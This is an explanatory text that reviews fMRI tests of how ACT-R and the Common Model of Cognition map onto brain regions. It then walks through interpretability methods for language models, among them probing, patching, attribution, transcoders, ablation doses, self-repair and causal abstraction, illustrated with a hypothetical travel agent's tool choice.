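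Borst and colleagues treat the regions in the table as the best available indicators of what the modules are doing. They don't claim a one-to-one mapping, and write that a module may activate other regions too, and that other processes may activate the module's region.

### A multitasking experiment with predictions made in advance

The 2010 experiment tested the idea that people can hold only one problem state at a time. Participants alternated between a ten-column subtraction and a ten-letter text entry, giving one digit and then one letter. Each task had an easy version that required no intermediate result. In the hard subtraction they had to remember whether they were borrowing, and in the hard text entry they had to remember a word and their position in it. In half of the trials they also listened to a short story and answered a question about it, a task that doesn't require a problem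 state according to the model.

When both tasks are hard, the model has to swap its problem state at every step, retrieving the old one from declarative memory each time. Borst and colleagues therefore expected activity in both the problem state region and the memory region to rise by more than the sum of the rises that each hard task causes alone. They published complete data from ten students, after excluding three others.

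| Region and module | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intraparietal sulcus (problem state) | No activity when both tasks are easy, and an extra rise when both are hard | Activity even when both were easy, and an extra rise only in trials with the story |
| Inferior frontal sulcus (declarative memory) | More activity for each hard task, and an extra rise when both are hard | More activity for hard subtraction, and for hard text entry only without the story; no extra rise |
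| Precentral gyrus (manual) | A lower, broader curve in harder conditions, with the same total | As predicted |
| Fusiform gyrus (visual) | More activity for hard subtraction, slightly less for hard text entry | More for hard subtraction, but no decrease for hard text entry |
| Auditory cortex (aural) | Activity only with the story, slightly less when the other tasks are hard | Activity only with the story; the slight decrease was not statistically significant |

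The successful prediction for the hand area is good evidence that the method can detect more than effort. The evidence for the problem state region is much weaker, because the extra rise was barely significant with the story (p = .049) and absent without it. The participants' behaviour fitted the model better, since making both tasks hard reduced accuracy on each by more than the sum of the separate effects.

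Borst and colleagues suggest that the parietal region was active in the easy condition either because it also helps to process the positions of things on a screen or because people used their problem state even though they didn't need to. If the first explanation is right, the region isn't specific to the module. For the memory region, they suggest that retrieving a recent problem state may be too quick to affect the signal, and conclude that the extra rise was "not an inevitable prediction". They may be right, but if a prediction can fail without the theory having to change, its success provides little support for the theory. To their credit, they reported the failures and didn't alter the model to fit them.

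### Letting the data choose the regions

*Using Data-Driven Model-Brain Mappings to Constrain Formal Models of Cognition* (Borst, Nijboer and colleagues, 2015) replaced the hand-picked regions with regions derived from scans. In model-based fMRI, a researcher calculates the predicted signal for a module and searches the whole brain for places where the measured signal follows it. The new mapping used a 2013 analysis by Borst and John Anderson of five datasets, each with its own ACT-R model. The tasks included learning pairs of items, algebra, information processing and the 2010 multitasking experiment.

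In Borst and Anderson's analysis, the predicted signals for declarative memory and the problem state both matched activity around the inferior frontal gyrus and in the anterior cingulate, which the older mapping assigns to the goal module. The problem state signal also matched a large area around the intraparietal sulcus. To separate the two modules, they looked for places where one module's predictions explained significantly more of the signal than the other's. This assigned the frontal region to declarative memory and the parietal region to the problem state. The clean separation is partly due to this method, because a region that matches both modules' predictions can still be assigned to the module it matches better.

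Borst and colleagues then expanded four of the five regions outwards from their best-matching points until each contained 100 voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain. The manual region contained only 80 because they restricted it to the precentral gyrus. *A Data-Driven Mapping of Five ACT-R Modules on the Brain*, an earlier conference version by Borst, Nijboer and colleagues, shows why. Without the restriction, the centre of the manual region lay further back, near the parietal lobe, and its signal fitted the predictions badly. The method needed prior knowledge of anatomy to find the hand area, even though this is among the best-understood regions of the brain.

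They tested the new regions on two further datasets. In the algebra task, 18 people solved problems such as 4 \$ 3, which stands for 4 + 3 + 2. In the multitasking experiment, 19 people followed a moving dot, counted high tones, or judged whether each letter matched the one two places earlier (the n-back task). The participants did each task alone and in every pair. The table shows how far each region moved, calculated from the published coordinates, and how well the predictions fitted the signal in the new region ($R^2$). An $R^2$ of 1 means the signal followed the predicted pattern exactly, and 0 means it didn't follow it at all.

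| Module | New region | Distance moved | $R^2$, algebra | $R^2$, multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem state | Intraparietal sulcus, further forward | 22 mm | .67 | .08 |
| Declarative memory | Inferior frontal sulcus | 9 mm | .82 | .26 |
| Manual (right hand) | Precentral gyrus | 11 mm | .89 | .88 |
| Aural | Superior temporal gyrus | 10 mm | Not reported | .63 |
| Visual | Middle occipital gyrus | 41 mm | .93 | .08 |

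The new positions for declarative memory, the manual module and the aural module were close to the old ones. The problem state's position was in the same groove but had shifted by more than the width of the original box. The visual module's new position was in a different part of the brain.

In the multitasking experiment, the new visual region responded to the moving dot and not to the letters, while the old region responded mostly to the letters. The brain data thus separated two processes that ACT-R had grouped under the label "visual". This agrees with a long-standing division in vision research between a pathway for where things are and one for what they are. Borst and colleagues conclude that ACT-R needs an additional module for spatial vision, and the conference paper recommends keeping the old region for the existing visual module.

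The predictions for the central modules were less accurate. The model predicted that problem state and memory activity would both increase greatly when people counted tones and did the n-back task together, because the two tasks would compete for the problem state. Activity in the problem state region decreased, and counting tones alone seemed not to involve the region. Borst and colleagues infer that the model was wrong, and that people may have counted by silently repeating the number to themselves. This is plausible, but the data would look the same if the model were right and the problem state were mapped to the wrong region, so other evidence is needed to show whether to change the model or the mapping.

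A researcher who uses a model to find a brain region must not then use that region to confirm the same model, because the region was selected for agreeing with it. The mapping therefore used five datasets, and the test used two others.

Some support comes from a study that didn't use a model to choose its brain regions. In *Activity in the fronto-parietal network indicates numerical inductive reasoning beyond calculation*, Liang, Jia and colleagues (2016) asked 15 students to find the rule in number series such as 5, 11, 17, and compared their brain activity with that during ordinary sums. The series produced more activity in a left prefrontal area that overlaps the new memory region and, at a more lenient statistical threshold, in parietal areas close to the new problem state region. But the series were also harder, and students took longer over them and made more mistakes. The differences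 in activity remained after a statistical correction for both, but the result fits a general response to difficulty almost as well as it fits ACT-R.

Other researchers now assume the mapping instead of testing it. For instance, *Cortex level connectivity between ACT-R modules during EEG-based n-back task* assigns the modules to patches of cortex and then measures information flow between those patches. Its results describe communication between ACT-R modules only if that assignment is correct.

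### The Common Model of Cognition

Stronger evidence might come from the connections between regions. The Common Model of Cognition is an attempt by the designers of several architectures, including ACT-R and Soar, to write down what they agree on. It has five components. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, a study of Parkinson's disease, lists the regions that researchers have matched to them:

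| Component | Region |
|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Hippocampus and medial temporal lobe |
| Working memory | Prefrontal cortex |
| Procedural memory | Basal ganglia, which include the caudate nucleus |
| Perception | Visual, auditory and other sensory cortex |
| Action | Motor cortex |

In 2021, Stocco, Sibert and colleagues, in *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data*, tested the model on scans of 200 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain data. The participants had performed seven tasks from different areas of cognition. The researchers found a region for each component and translated the links between components into connections between regions. They then used Dynamic Causal Modeling, a method for estimating how activity in one region influences another. In its simplest linear form, the equation is

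$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + Cu$$

where $x$ is the activity of the regions, $u$ is the input from the task, $C$ says where that input arrives, and $A$ contains the strengths of the connections. Each theory of the brain's organisation allows some connections in $A$ and sets the others to zero. Stocco and colleagues compared the Common Model with six alternatives. Three were hierarchies, and three were hub-and-spoke designs, in which one region communicates with all the others. The Common Model explained the data far better than any alternative, in each task and in all of them together.

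This is a much larger test than the Borst experiments, and it addresses the organisation of the whole system. It provides less evidence about what each region does, because it compares patterns of connections. Renaming the working memory region "planner", or replacing its label with G0034 as McDermott suggested, would not change the fit as long as the connections stayed the same. The result also ranks only seven candidates, and an untested one might fit better. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom helped to create the Common Model and also co-wrote this study, so tests by other groups would be particularly valuable.

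The later tests come mostly from the same group. Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021), in *Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data*, inferred the connections from the data. Their method, Granger causality, draws a connection from one region to another if past activity in the first helps to predict activity in the second. The resulting network shared many connections with the Common Model, which reduces the worry that the earlier 2021 result depended on which rival models were chosen. However, the study used the same scans as the earlier one, leaving out those from a motor task.

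Sibert, Stocco and Hake (2021), in *The structured mind at rest*, found that the Common Model also gave the best account of brain activity in people resting in the scanner. A fuller paper, also titled *The Structured Mind at Rest*, describes how the method had to change. Resting people receive no task input, so the researchers simulated task events, and they chose brain regions using the combined results of many earlier studies. Finding the same pattern of connections at rest and during tasks suggests a stable organisation, but it also makes it harder to attribute the pattern to the specific jobs the components do during a task.

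The Common Model and ACT-R also differ in how they map memory to brain regions. In ACT-R, activity in the prefrontal cortex is treated as a sign of declarative memory, whereas the Common Model places working memory there and long-term memory in the medial temporal lobe. The two mappings are compatible if the prefrontal region directs retrieval and the temporal region stores what is retrieved, but then "memory" names at least two processes in different parts of the brain. HM, a patient who could no longer form long-term memories of new events, had lost much of his medial temporal lobe on both sides, which supports placing storage there.

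### Reverse inference, reuse and the multiple-demand network

The psychologist Russell Poldrack raised the best-known objection to reading mental processes off brain scans in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). An experimenter usually makes people perform a process and sees which regions respond. A researcher who sees a region respond and concludes that people performed the process is reasoning backwards, which Poldrack calls reverse inference. Bayes' rule shows what this requires:

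$$P(\text{process} \mid \text{activity}) = \frac{P(\text{activity} \mid \text{process})\,P(\text{process})}{P(\text{activity})}$$

The conclusion is weaker when other mental processes also activate the region. Poldrack's example was Broca's area, a part of the frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language. In a database of published results, it was active in about 19% of the comparisons that involved language and about 8% of those that didn't. If the odds were even beforehand, activity there raises the probability that language is involved from 0.50 to only 0.69.

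According to the 2015 paper, ACT-R's claim is that a region is necessarily active when its module is. This is a claim about $P(\text{activity} \mid \text{process})$, so an inactive region can refute a model in which its module was working. Borst and colleagues used the tone-counting data this way, and Poldrack's objection doesn't apply to that use. An active region, however, supports the model only to the extent that nothing else in the task would have activated it. In 2014 the psychologist Florian Hutzler replied to Poldrack that reverse inference can be much stronger when researchers consider one particular task, because fewer processes could then explain the activity. This helps ACT-R in simple tasks, where a good model rules out most alternatives. In the 2010 experiment, screen-based spatial processing remained a possible explanation, which the researchers themselves suggested.

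In *Neural reuse* (2010), Michael Anderson (not ACT-R's John Anderson) argued more broadly that evolution and learning put existing brain circuits to new uses, so a typical region takes part in tasks from many domains, such as language, memory and movement. On this view, abilities differ mostly in which regions work together. In *Large-scale brain networks in affective and social neuroscience* (2013), Barrett and Satpute likewise describe the idea that emotional, social and cognitive phenomena belong to distinct regions or networks as a long-held assumption.

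ACT-R allows for neural reuse across tasks, because its modules aren't specific to subjects like algebra or spelling. Its problem state is supposed to serve any task with an intermediate result, so the theory predicts that the same region will be active in subtraction and text entry. Reuse is a problem for ACT-R when one region serves two of its modules, as the inferior frontal region seems to do.

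The multiple-demand network, named by the neuroscientist John Duncan, is a set of frontal and parietal regions that respond to many kinds of difficult task. It makes this problem more serious because it includes the inferior frontal sulcus, the intraparietal sulcus and an area around the anterior cingulate, almost exactly where ACT-R puts declarative memory, the problem state and the goal. In *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013) compared harder and easier versions of seven tasks and found that these regions generally responded more to the harder version. They located the regions in each person separately, so the overlap between tasks isn't simply an effect of averaging different brains.

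ACT-R's models usually predict more retrievals and more changes of problem state in harder tasks, so in many experiments they and the multiple-demand account predict the same result. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a task that is harder without requiring more retrieval, or one that requires more retrieval without affecting the problem state. The two regions did differ in the 2010 experiment, where only the parietal one showed the extra rise, but ACT-R had predicted the rise in both. The decrease in the 2015 multitasking experiment is hard to explain with either theory. People made the most n-back errors when they also counted tones, so a simple difficulty account would predict more activity in that condition, unless they had partly given up. They did miss more responses in that condition (1.7% against 0.9%), but the difference is small, so it is weak evidence that they had.

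### How much of the one-to-one mapping survives

The mapping holds best for the modules closest to the senses and muscles. Predictions for the right hand fitted well in every experiment. There is also causal evidence for linking the manual module to the motor cortex, because doctors have long known that damage to its hand area impairs movement of the opposite hand. But the module's predicted signal also matched activity outside the motor cortex, so the correspondence is strong but not exclusive. The visual module turned out to need at least two regions with different functions.

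The evidence so far is against a one-to-one mapping between brain regions and the modules for declarative memory, the problem state and the goal. Two of these modules match the same frontal region, one matches several regions, and all three fall within a network that responds to many kinds of difficulty. The regions still carry useful information about the modules, at least in tasks that researchers already understand well, so the central modules are "readable" by the grades set out earlier, but only in some tasks. Scans record activity without altering it, so they can't establish the causal or selective grade, however well a model's predictions fit. The Borst and Stocco studies used neither of the methods that could, which are studying people with brain injuries, ideally with a double dissociation between the modules, and briefly disturbing a region, for example with magnetic stimulation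 through the skull.

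## Finding a candidate process and ablating it

A researcher can change any number in a language model and run the model again, which isn't possible with a living brain. To test whether the travel agent's model contains a tool router, the researcher looks for components that might form one, removes them, and checks which abilities get worse. The table lists the usual steps in order.

| Step | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
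|---|---|---|
| 1. Write minimal pairs of prompts | The model can do the task and responds to the detail that matters | How it does so |
| 2. Train a probe | The activations contain the information | Whether the model uses it |
| 3. Patch activations | Changing this part changes the output | Whether the part does only this job |
| 4. Rank neurons by attribution | Which neurons are worth testing | Their real effects, because the scores are estimates |
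| 5. Trace features with transcoders | A possible route from prompt to answer | What the attention heads contribute |
| 6. Ablate the candidates | The model relies on them for this task | How much damage other components made up for |
| 7. Test unrelated tasks | The damage is selective among the tasks tested | Tasks that nobody tested |

### Prompts that differ in one detail

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in one respect and require different answers, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". Han, Andreas and colleagues wrote minimal pairs for 46 tasks in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). Both prompts in a pair had the same number of tokens, so every position in one had a counterpart in the other. The researchers kept a pair only if the model answered both prompts correctly, and they dropped a task for any model that got fewer than 60% of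 the task's pairs right, where guessing would give 25%. They needed tasks the model could do because removing parts of a model that can't do a task reveals nothing about how the task is done.

For tool choice, one could compare the prompts "Flight: done. Hotel: open. Next tool:" and "Flight: open. Hotel: done. Next tool:". Both contain the same words, so the model has to work out which booking is missing. "Find a flight" and "find a hotel" would make a poor pair, because a component that merely copies the word "flight" would look like a tool router.

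### Probing and patching

The simplest probe is linear. It takes the activation vector $h$ at one layer and position and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where training on labelled examples sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If $p$ is close to 1 on new prompts whenever the hotel is still open, and close to 0 otherwise, the activations contain that fact.

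The model may not use a signal that a probe can read. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to an ordinary language model. The neuron is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, and it has no outgoing connections. A probe could read gender from it perfectly, even though the neuron can't affect the output. Trained models also contain unused signals, and some of the probes for a coming rhyme described in the section on the planner detect one.

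A powerful probe can also work out or memorise the answer itself. Researchers disagreed for years about how complex a probe should be, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the question was never settled. A partial remedy is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels to see how much of its success could come from memorising.

Activation patching tests use more directly. The researcher runs a source prompt and saves its activations, then runs a base prompt and overwrites one activation with the saved value before the run continues. If $h^s$ and $h^b$ are the two vectors and the researcher patches coordinate $i$, the rest of the network receives

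$$h^{s \to b} = (h^b_1, \dots, h^s_i, \dots, h^b_d).$$

If the model now names the flight tool instead of the hotel tool, that coordinate affects the choice. The patch can cover a neuron, a head, a direction or a whole layer, but larger patches are less informative. For example, patching the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer always changes the answer, because the network computes its answer from that vector alone.

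Patching small components one at a time takes a lot of computing. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models Han and colleagues studied, has 80 layers with 29,568 MLP neurons each, so patching every neuron separately would take about 2.4 million runs for each pair of prompts.

### Estimating the effect of every neuron at once

Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate for all neurons at once. Let $L$ be the model's logit for the correct tool minus its logit for the wrong one, where a logit is the raw score that the network converts into a probability. The score of neuron $i$ is

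$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on each of the two prompts, and the gradient $\partial L / \partial z_i$ measures how much $L$ changes when the activation changes slightly. The table applies the formula to three neurons, using invented numbers.

| Neuron | Activation, hotel open | Activation, flight open | Gradient | Score |
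|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| B | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

For neuron A, the calculation is (2.4 − 0.4) × 0.04 = 0.08, so replacing its activation with the alternative value should lower $L$ by about 0.08. Neuron B's activation differs more between the prompts, but it hardly affects the output. Neuron C strongly affects the output, but its activation is the same on both prompts, so its score is zero. Attribution therefore finds the neurons through which the difference between two prompts affects the output. It can miss neurons that the task needs on both prompts, such as those that help the model read the prompt.

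The estimate also assumes that $L$ changes linearly with a neuron's activation. Suppose that $L$ depends on neuron A's activation $z$ as $z - 0.2z^2$. The slope at 2.4 is 0.04, as in the table, but patching the neuron to 0.4 lowers $L$ by 0.88, eleven times the estimate, because the curve is almost flat at 2.4. Researchers therefore have to check the highest-scoring neurons with real patches, and they may miss a neuron like A because its estimated effect is too small for it to be checked.

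Han and colleagues scored MLP neurons at the last position of the prompt and added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task. They then took the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model. Attention heads weren't among the candidates.

### Tracing features through the layers

Because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, some researchers replace neurons with features. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for one MLP layer. It approximates the layer's output as

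$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $x$ is the input to the layer and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training keeps most entries of $f$ at zero, so each input activates only a few features, and people can try to name them.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer to study how Qwen-3 models carry out an agent's memory operations. They traced each operation in four steps:

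1. For each prompt, they estimated how strongly each active feature affected later features and the output. They kept at most 4,096 features and removed the weakest connections.
2. They selected the 50 to 200 features that recurred across prompts.
3. They followed the strongest connections from the input to the output.
4. They ablated the main features on prompts that they hadn't used in the earlier steps.

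This method holds the attention patterns fixed so that it can calculate the effects exactly. As a result, it can't detect a process that works by changing which positions the heads attend to. A model that picks a tool from a list in its prompt could rely heavily on such changes. Mao and colleagues therefore say that "no detectable signal" in their results refers only to the pathway through the MLP layers. They also traced only successful answers, so their circuits describe what the model does when it is right.

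Feature names need the same caution as McDermott's program labels. Researchers choose a name after looking at the texts that activate a feature and the words it makes more likely. A name such as "tool selection" is therefore a hypothesis that ablation can test.

### Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation

Zero ablation sets an activation to 0. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over many texts, and counterfactual ablation replaces it with its value on the alternative prompt. Han and colleagues compared all three in Qwen2.5-32B. They ablated the neurons most important for one task and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on other tasks.

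| Method | Language neurons: loss on other language tasks | Language neurons: loss on reasoning tasks | Formal reasoning neurons: loss on other formal tasks | Formal reasoning neurons: loss on all other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 19.6 | 0.4 | 32.9 | 2.7 |
| Mean | 6.2 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Zero | 8.5 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |

All three methods show the same selective pattern, but counterfactual ablation causes losses two to five times larger on similar tasks because it gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. A 20-point drop is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher names the method.

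Counterfactual ablation can miss neurons that a task needs if their activations are almost the same on both prompts. For example, neurons that process grammar have almost the same activations on two arithmetic prompts that differ by one digit. Swapping those activations would barely affect the answer even if the model needed the neurons to read the question. The loss of 0.4 points on reasoning tasks is therefore weak evidence that reasoning doesn't need the language neurons. The loss of 0.7 points under zero ablation is better evidence, because that method removes the activations.

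The three methods also differ in how far they push each neuron. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all of them on one scale. If a component's activation is $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, then setting it to a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. The same ablation method can be much more drastic for one component than for another. Suppose that $a = 3$, $a' = 1$ and the average over many texts is 2.5. Mean ablation then has a dose of +0.5 and leaves half the signal in place, while zero ablation has a dose of −2 and pushes the component further towards the wrong answer than a swap would. For a component with activations of 1 and −1, zero ablation has a dose of 0 and removes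 exactly the difference.

Any of these methods can produce a combination of activations that no real prompt would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with natural activations that fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, 41% further out than any natural point. They found such shifts in practice with three popular methods. A shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network, but it can also activate pathways that ordinary prompts never use, and so produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. Han and colleagues prefer counterfactual ablation because it keeps activations within their natural distribution, but although this is true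 of each neuron separately, it is not necessarily true of a combination.

### Controls and the number of parts to remove

Removing a thousand neurons may do damage wherever they are. Mao and colleagues therefore compared each circuit with randomly chosen features that were active in the same layers and at the same position, averaging over five random draws. Their measure, the causal gap, is

$$\left|\,\overline{\Delta p}_{\text{circuit}} - \overline{\Delta p}_{\text{random}}\,\right|$$

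where $\overline{\Delta p}$ is the average change in the probability of the model's original answer. If ablating the circuit lowers that probability by 0.30 and ablating the random features lowers it by 0.04, the gap is 0.26.

Ablating random parts usually does much less damage than ablating the candidates, so comparing the two can't show whether the type of damage is special. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control for a set of three attention heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three and kept the 16 closest to the real set in depth, harm to the task and overall effect on the output. A test of the travel agent could use the same kind of control. If other ablations that harm tool choice equally also spare memory, the supposed tool router isn't unusually selective.

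Researchers can't confirm the components with the same data they used to find them, as was also true of ACT-R's brain regions. Mao and colleagues held back 30% of their prompts for the ablations. Ahmad and colleagues chose their candidates from the model's weights alone and fixed the list before any intervention.

The number of components to remove is partly arbitrary, and the choice can make the same model look very modular or only slightly modular. When Han and colleagues ablated the top 0.05% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by 15.0 points on tasks of the same kind and by 1.2 points on others. When they ablated the top 5%, accuracy fell by 43.0 and 16.6 points, respectively.

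Removing too few features can also mislead. One of the operations that Mao and colleagues studied extracts facts from a conversation. With ten features removed, its causal gap was 0.70 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.22 in the 8-billion-parameter one. With a hundred removed, the gap hardly changed in the smaller model (0.72) but rose to 0.36 in the larger. They conclude that the operation is spread over more features in the larger model. Testing only ten would have made that model's circuit look much weaker than it is, so it's better to report results for a range of feature counts.

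### Overlap between two sets of neurons

If a researcher finds one set of neurons for choosing tools and another for planning, they can compare the members. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of 1,000 neurons with 200 in common share 20% of their members, but their Jaccard index is 200/1,800, or 11%.

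Two random sets of neurons overlap slightly by chance. If each set contains 0.1% of a network's neurons, about 0.1% of the neurons in one will also be in the other. In Qwen2.5-72B, each set would have 2,365 neurons, and the two would share two or three on average. The Jaccard index would be about 0.05%, half the shared fraction, because the union is almost twice as large as either set.

Han and colleagues found an average Jaccard index of 3.0% between tasks from different domains, such as arithmetic and social reasoning. That is about 60 times the chance level, so the low figure doesn't show almost complete separation. With the top 5% of neurons, the index was 10.2%, about four times a chance level of 2.6%.

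Comparing the overlap with chance across the whole network is a lenient test, because important neurons tend to be concentrated in particular layers. Two random sets drawn from the same fifth of the network would share 0.5% of their members, which corresponds to an index of about 0.25%. An overlap of 3.0% would still be twelve times that. So tasks from different domains do share some neurons, but only ablation can show whether those neurons matter.

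### Backup components and the Hydra effect

Ablating a component may do little damage because other components compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let every later layer respond.

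In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though it should be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some MLP layers that had been reducing the answer's logit reduced it less. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages backups.

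In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the effect in models of several families and sizes on ordinary text. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied a great deal from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Part of it came from the rescaling step before the output, and part from small groups of neurons.

GPT-2 small completes the well-studied prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gong and colleagues report that the correct name leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits, and that removing the three attention heads that normally supply it changes this lead by only 0.28. Eight backup heads take over when these three are removed, so the small change understates how much the three normally contribute. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations.

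To find such backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main set $S$. Its score is the growth in its effect:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ after removing } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ in the intact model})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much the ablation changes the model's output. A known backup head scored higher than another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing one of the matched wrong sets instead gave a figure of about 40%, so the result depended on which heads were removed rather than on damage in general.

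Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation is already present in the intact model. On a true-or-false task, they changed the dose $\lambda$ of one or two key neurons and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later component $r$ to the answer. In 68 of 81 cases, the contribution depended reliably on the dose, close to a straight line:

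$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

For 52 of these components, the slope $\gamma_r$ was negative, which means they counteract the key neurons all the time. Ablation weakens the signal that they counteract, so they counteract it less and seem to compensate for the damage. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in the GPT-2 circuit also fitted this pattern.

The two accounts may be compatible. A component with $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$ contributes nothing in the intact model, where $\lambda = 1$, and 0.5 when $\lambda$ falls to 0. It would look dormant in an ordinary test even though its response follows a fixed rule. The evidence for a single rule is still narrow because it comes mainly from one task and from components chosen for their links to words meaning "true" and "false".

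If ablating heads in the travel agent doesn't impair its choice of tools, those heads may still have had a role in that choice. The researcher should compare the ablation's direct effect with its total effect, then repeat the ablation with any backups ablated too.

### Directions that work only when patched

Patching can also mislead in the opposite way, by making an unused direction look important. Makelov and colleagues described such an illusion in 2023. Suppose the activations in part of a network have two coordinates. The first is −1 for the base prompt and +1 for the source prompt, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for both prompts, but changing it would change the output. The activations are therefore (−1, 0) for the base prompt and (1, 0) for the source prompt.

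Patching either coordinate alone does nothing. But if a researcher patches along the diagonal between them, the difference of (2, 0) contributes (1, 1), and the base activation becomes

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. The patch has made a signal that the model ignores affect the output through a coordinate that the model wasn't using, so the diagonal looks like the direction that carries the model's decision. The risk of this false result is greatest with methods such as Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which train a direction until patching it gives the desired output.

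Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a patch can move activations in directions that later layers ignore without being misleading, since a genuine representation may partly lie in those directions. *Parasite Features* shows that a patch can mislead even without using such directions. Its example is an invented English grammar rule in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible form of DAS to find a direction in the model Pythia-1B that seemed to implement this rule. Patching it linked a direction that distinguishes gender to another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

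They found the same problem in a more plausible case, the carried 1 in sums such as 27 + 64. Patching two dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B changed the tens digit as predicted, which seemed to locate the carried 1. But ablating those dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly relied on them to add. Ablating random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.1% on average.

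This comparison is a useful check on any patching result, although backups could also explain a small loss, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. Plotting the patched dimensions is another check. In both misleading cases, the prompts separated along one line while the output changed along a line perpendicular to it. In a genuine case, where the model matched verbs to singular or plural subjects, the two lines could coincide.

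### The place to edit, and rival circuits

Engineers often want to locate a process so that they can repair it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether the layers that seem to store a fact, according to a form of activation patching, are the best layers in which to change it. The patching results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. One plausible reason is that all layers write to the same residual stream, so editing one layer can override a fact that other layers normally supply.

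Mao and colleagues ran into a related problem in 2026. They used ablation to confirm circuits for extracting and using remembered facts, but amplifying those circuits proved fragile in a working agent, so the team used the circuits to diagnose errors instead. An engineer who wants to repair tool choice has to test the repair itself, both on tool choice and on everything else the agent does.

A search can also return a different circuit each time. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues showed that several circuits in one network can reproduce a behaviour equally well, and that one network can match several algorithms. To check for this, a researcher can repeat the search on separate halves of the prompts and use the Jaccard index to measure how much the two circuits overlap. If both circuits pass the ablation tests but share few members, the label "tool router" doesn't refer to a unique process, and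 the one-to-one grade fails.

Some rival explanations can both be true of the same network. For example, one algorithm might check whether two pairs of numbers match, while another describes only the check on the first pair. Other rivals may be illusions of the kind just described. Sutter and colleagues suggest in *Parasite Features* that such illusions add to the number of algorithms that seem to fit a network. Excluding them should shorten the list, but may still leave more than one algorithm.

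### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal way to state that a label corresponds to an internal process. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm with a named intermediate value, then tests whether changing part of the network has the same effect as changing that value in the algorithm.

Suppose the travel agent's prompt labels its tools A and B, and the algorithm first determines which service the traveller needs, then looks up that service's letter. The table shows two prompts and an intervention.

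| | Tool A | Tool B | Service needed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | Flights | Hotels | Hotel | B |
| Source prompt | Hotels | Flights | Flight | B |
| Base prompt with the source's "service needed" | Flights | Hotels | Flight | A |

Both prompts have the answer B, but moving "flight" into the base prompt should change the answer to A. A patch that copied only the source's answer would leave the answer at B, so this test distinguishes the choice of service from the choice of letter. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

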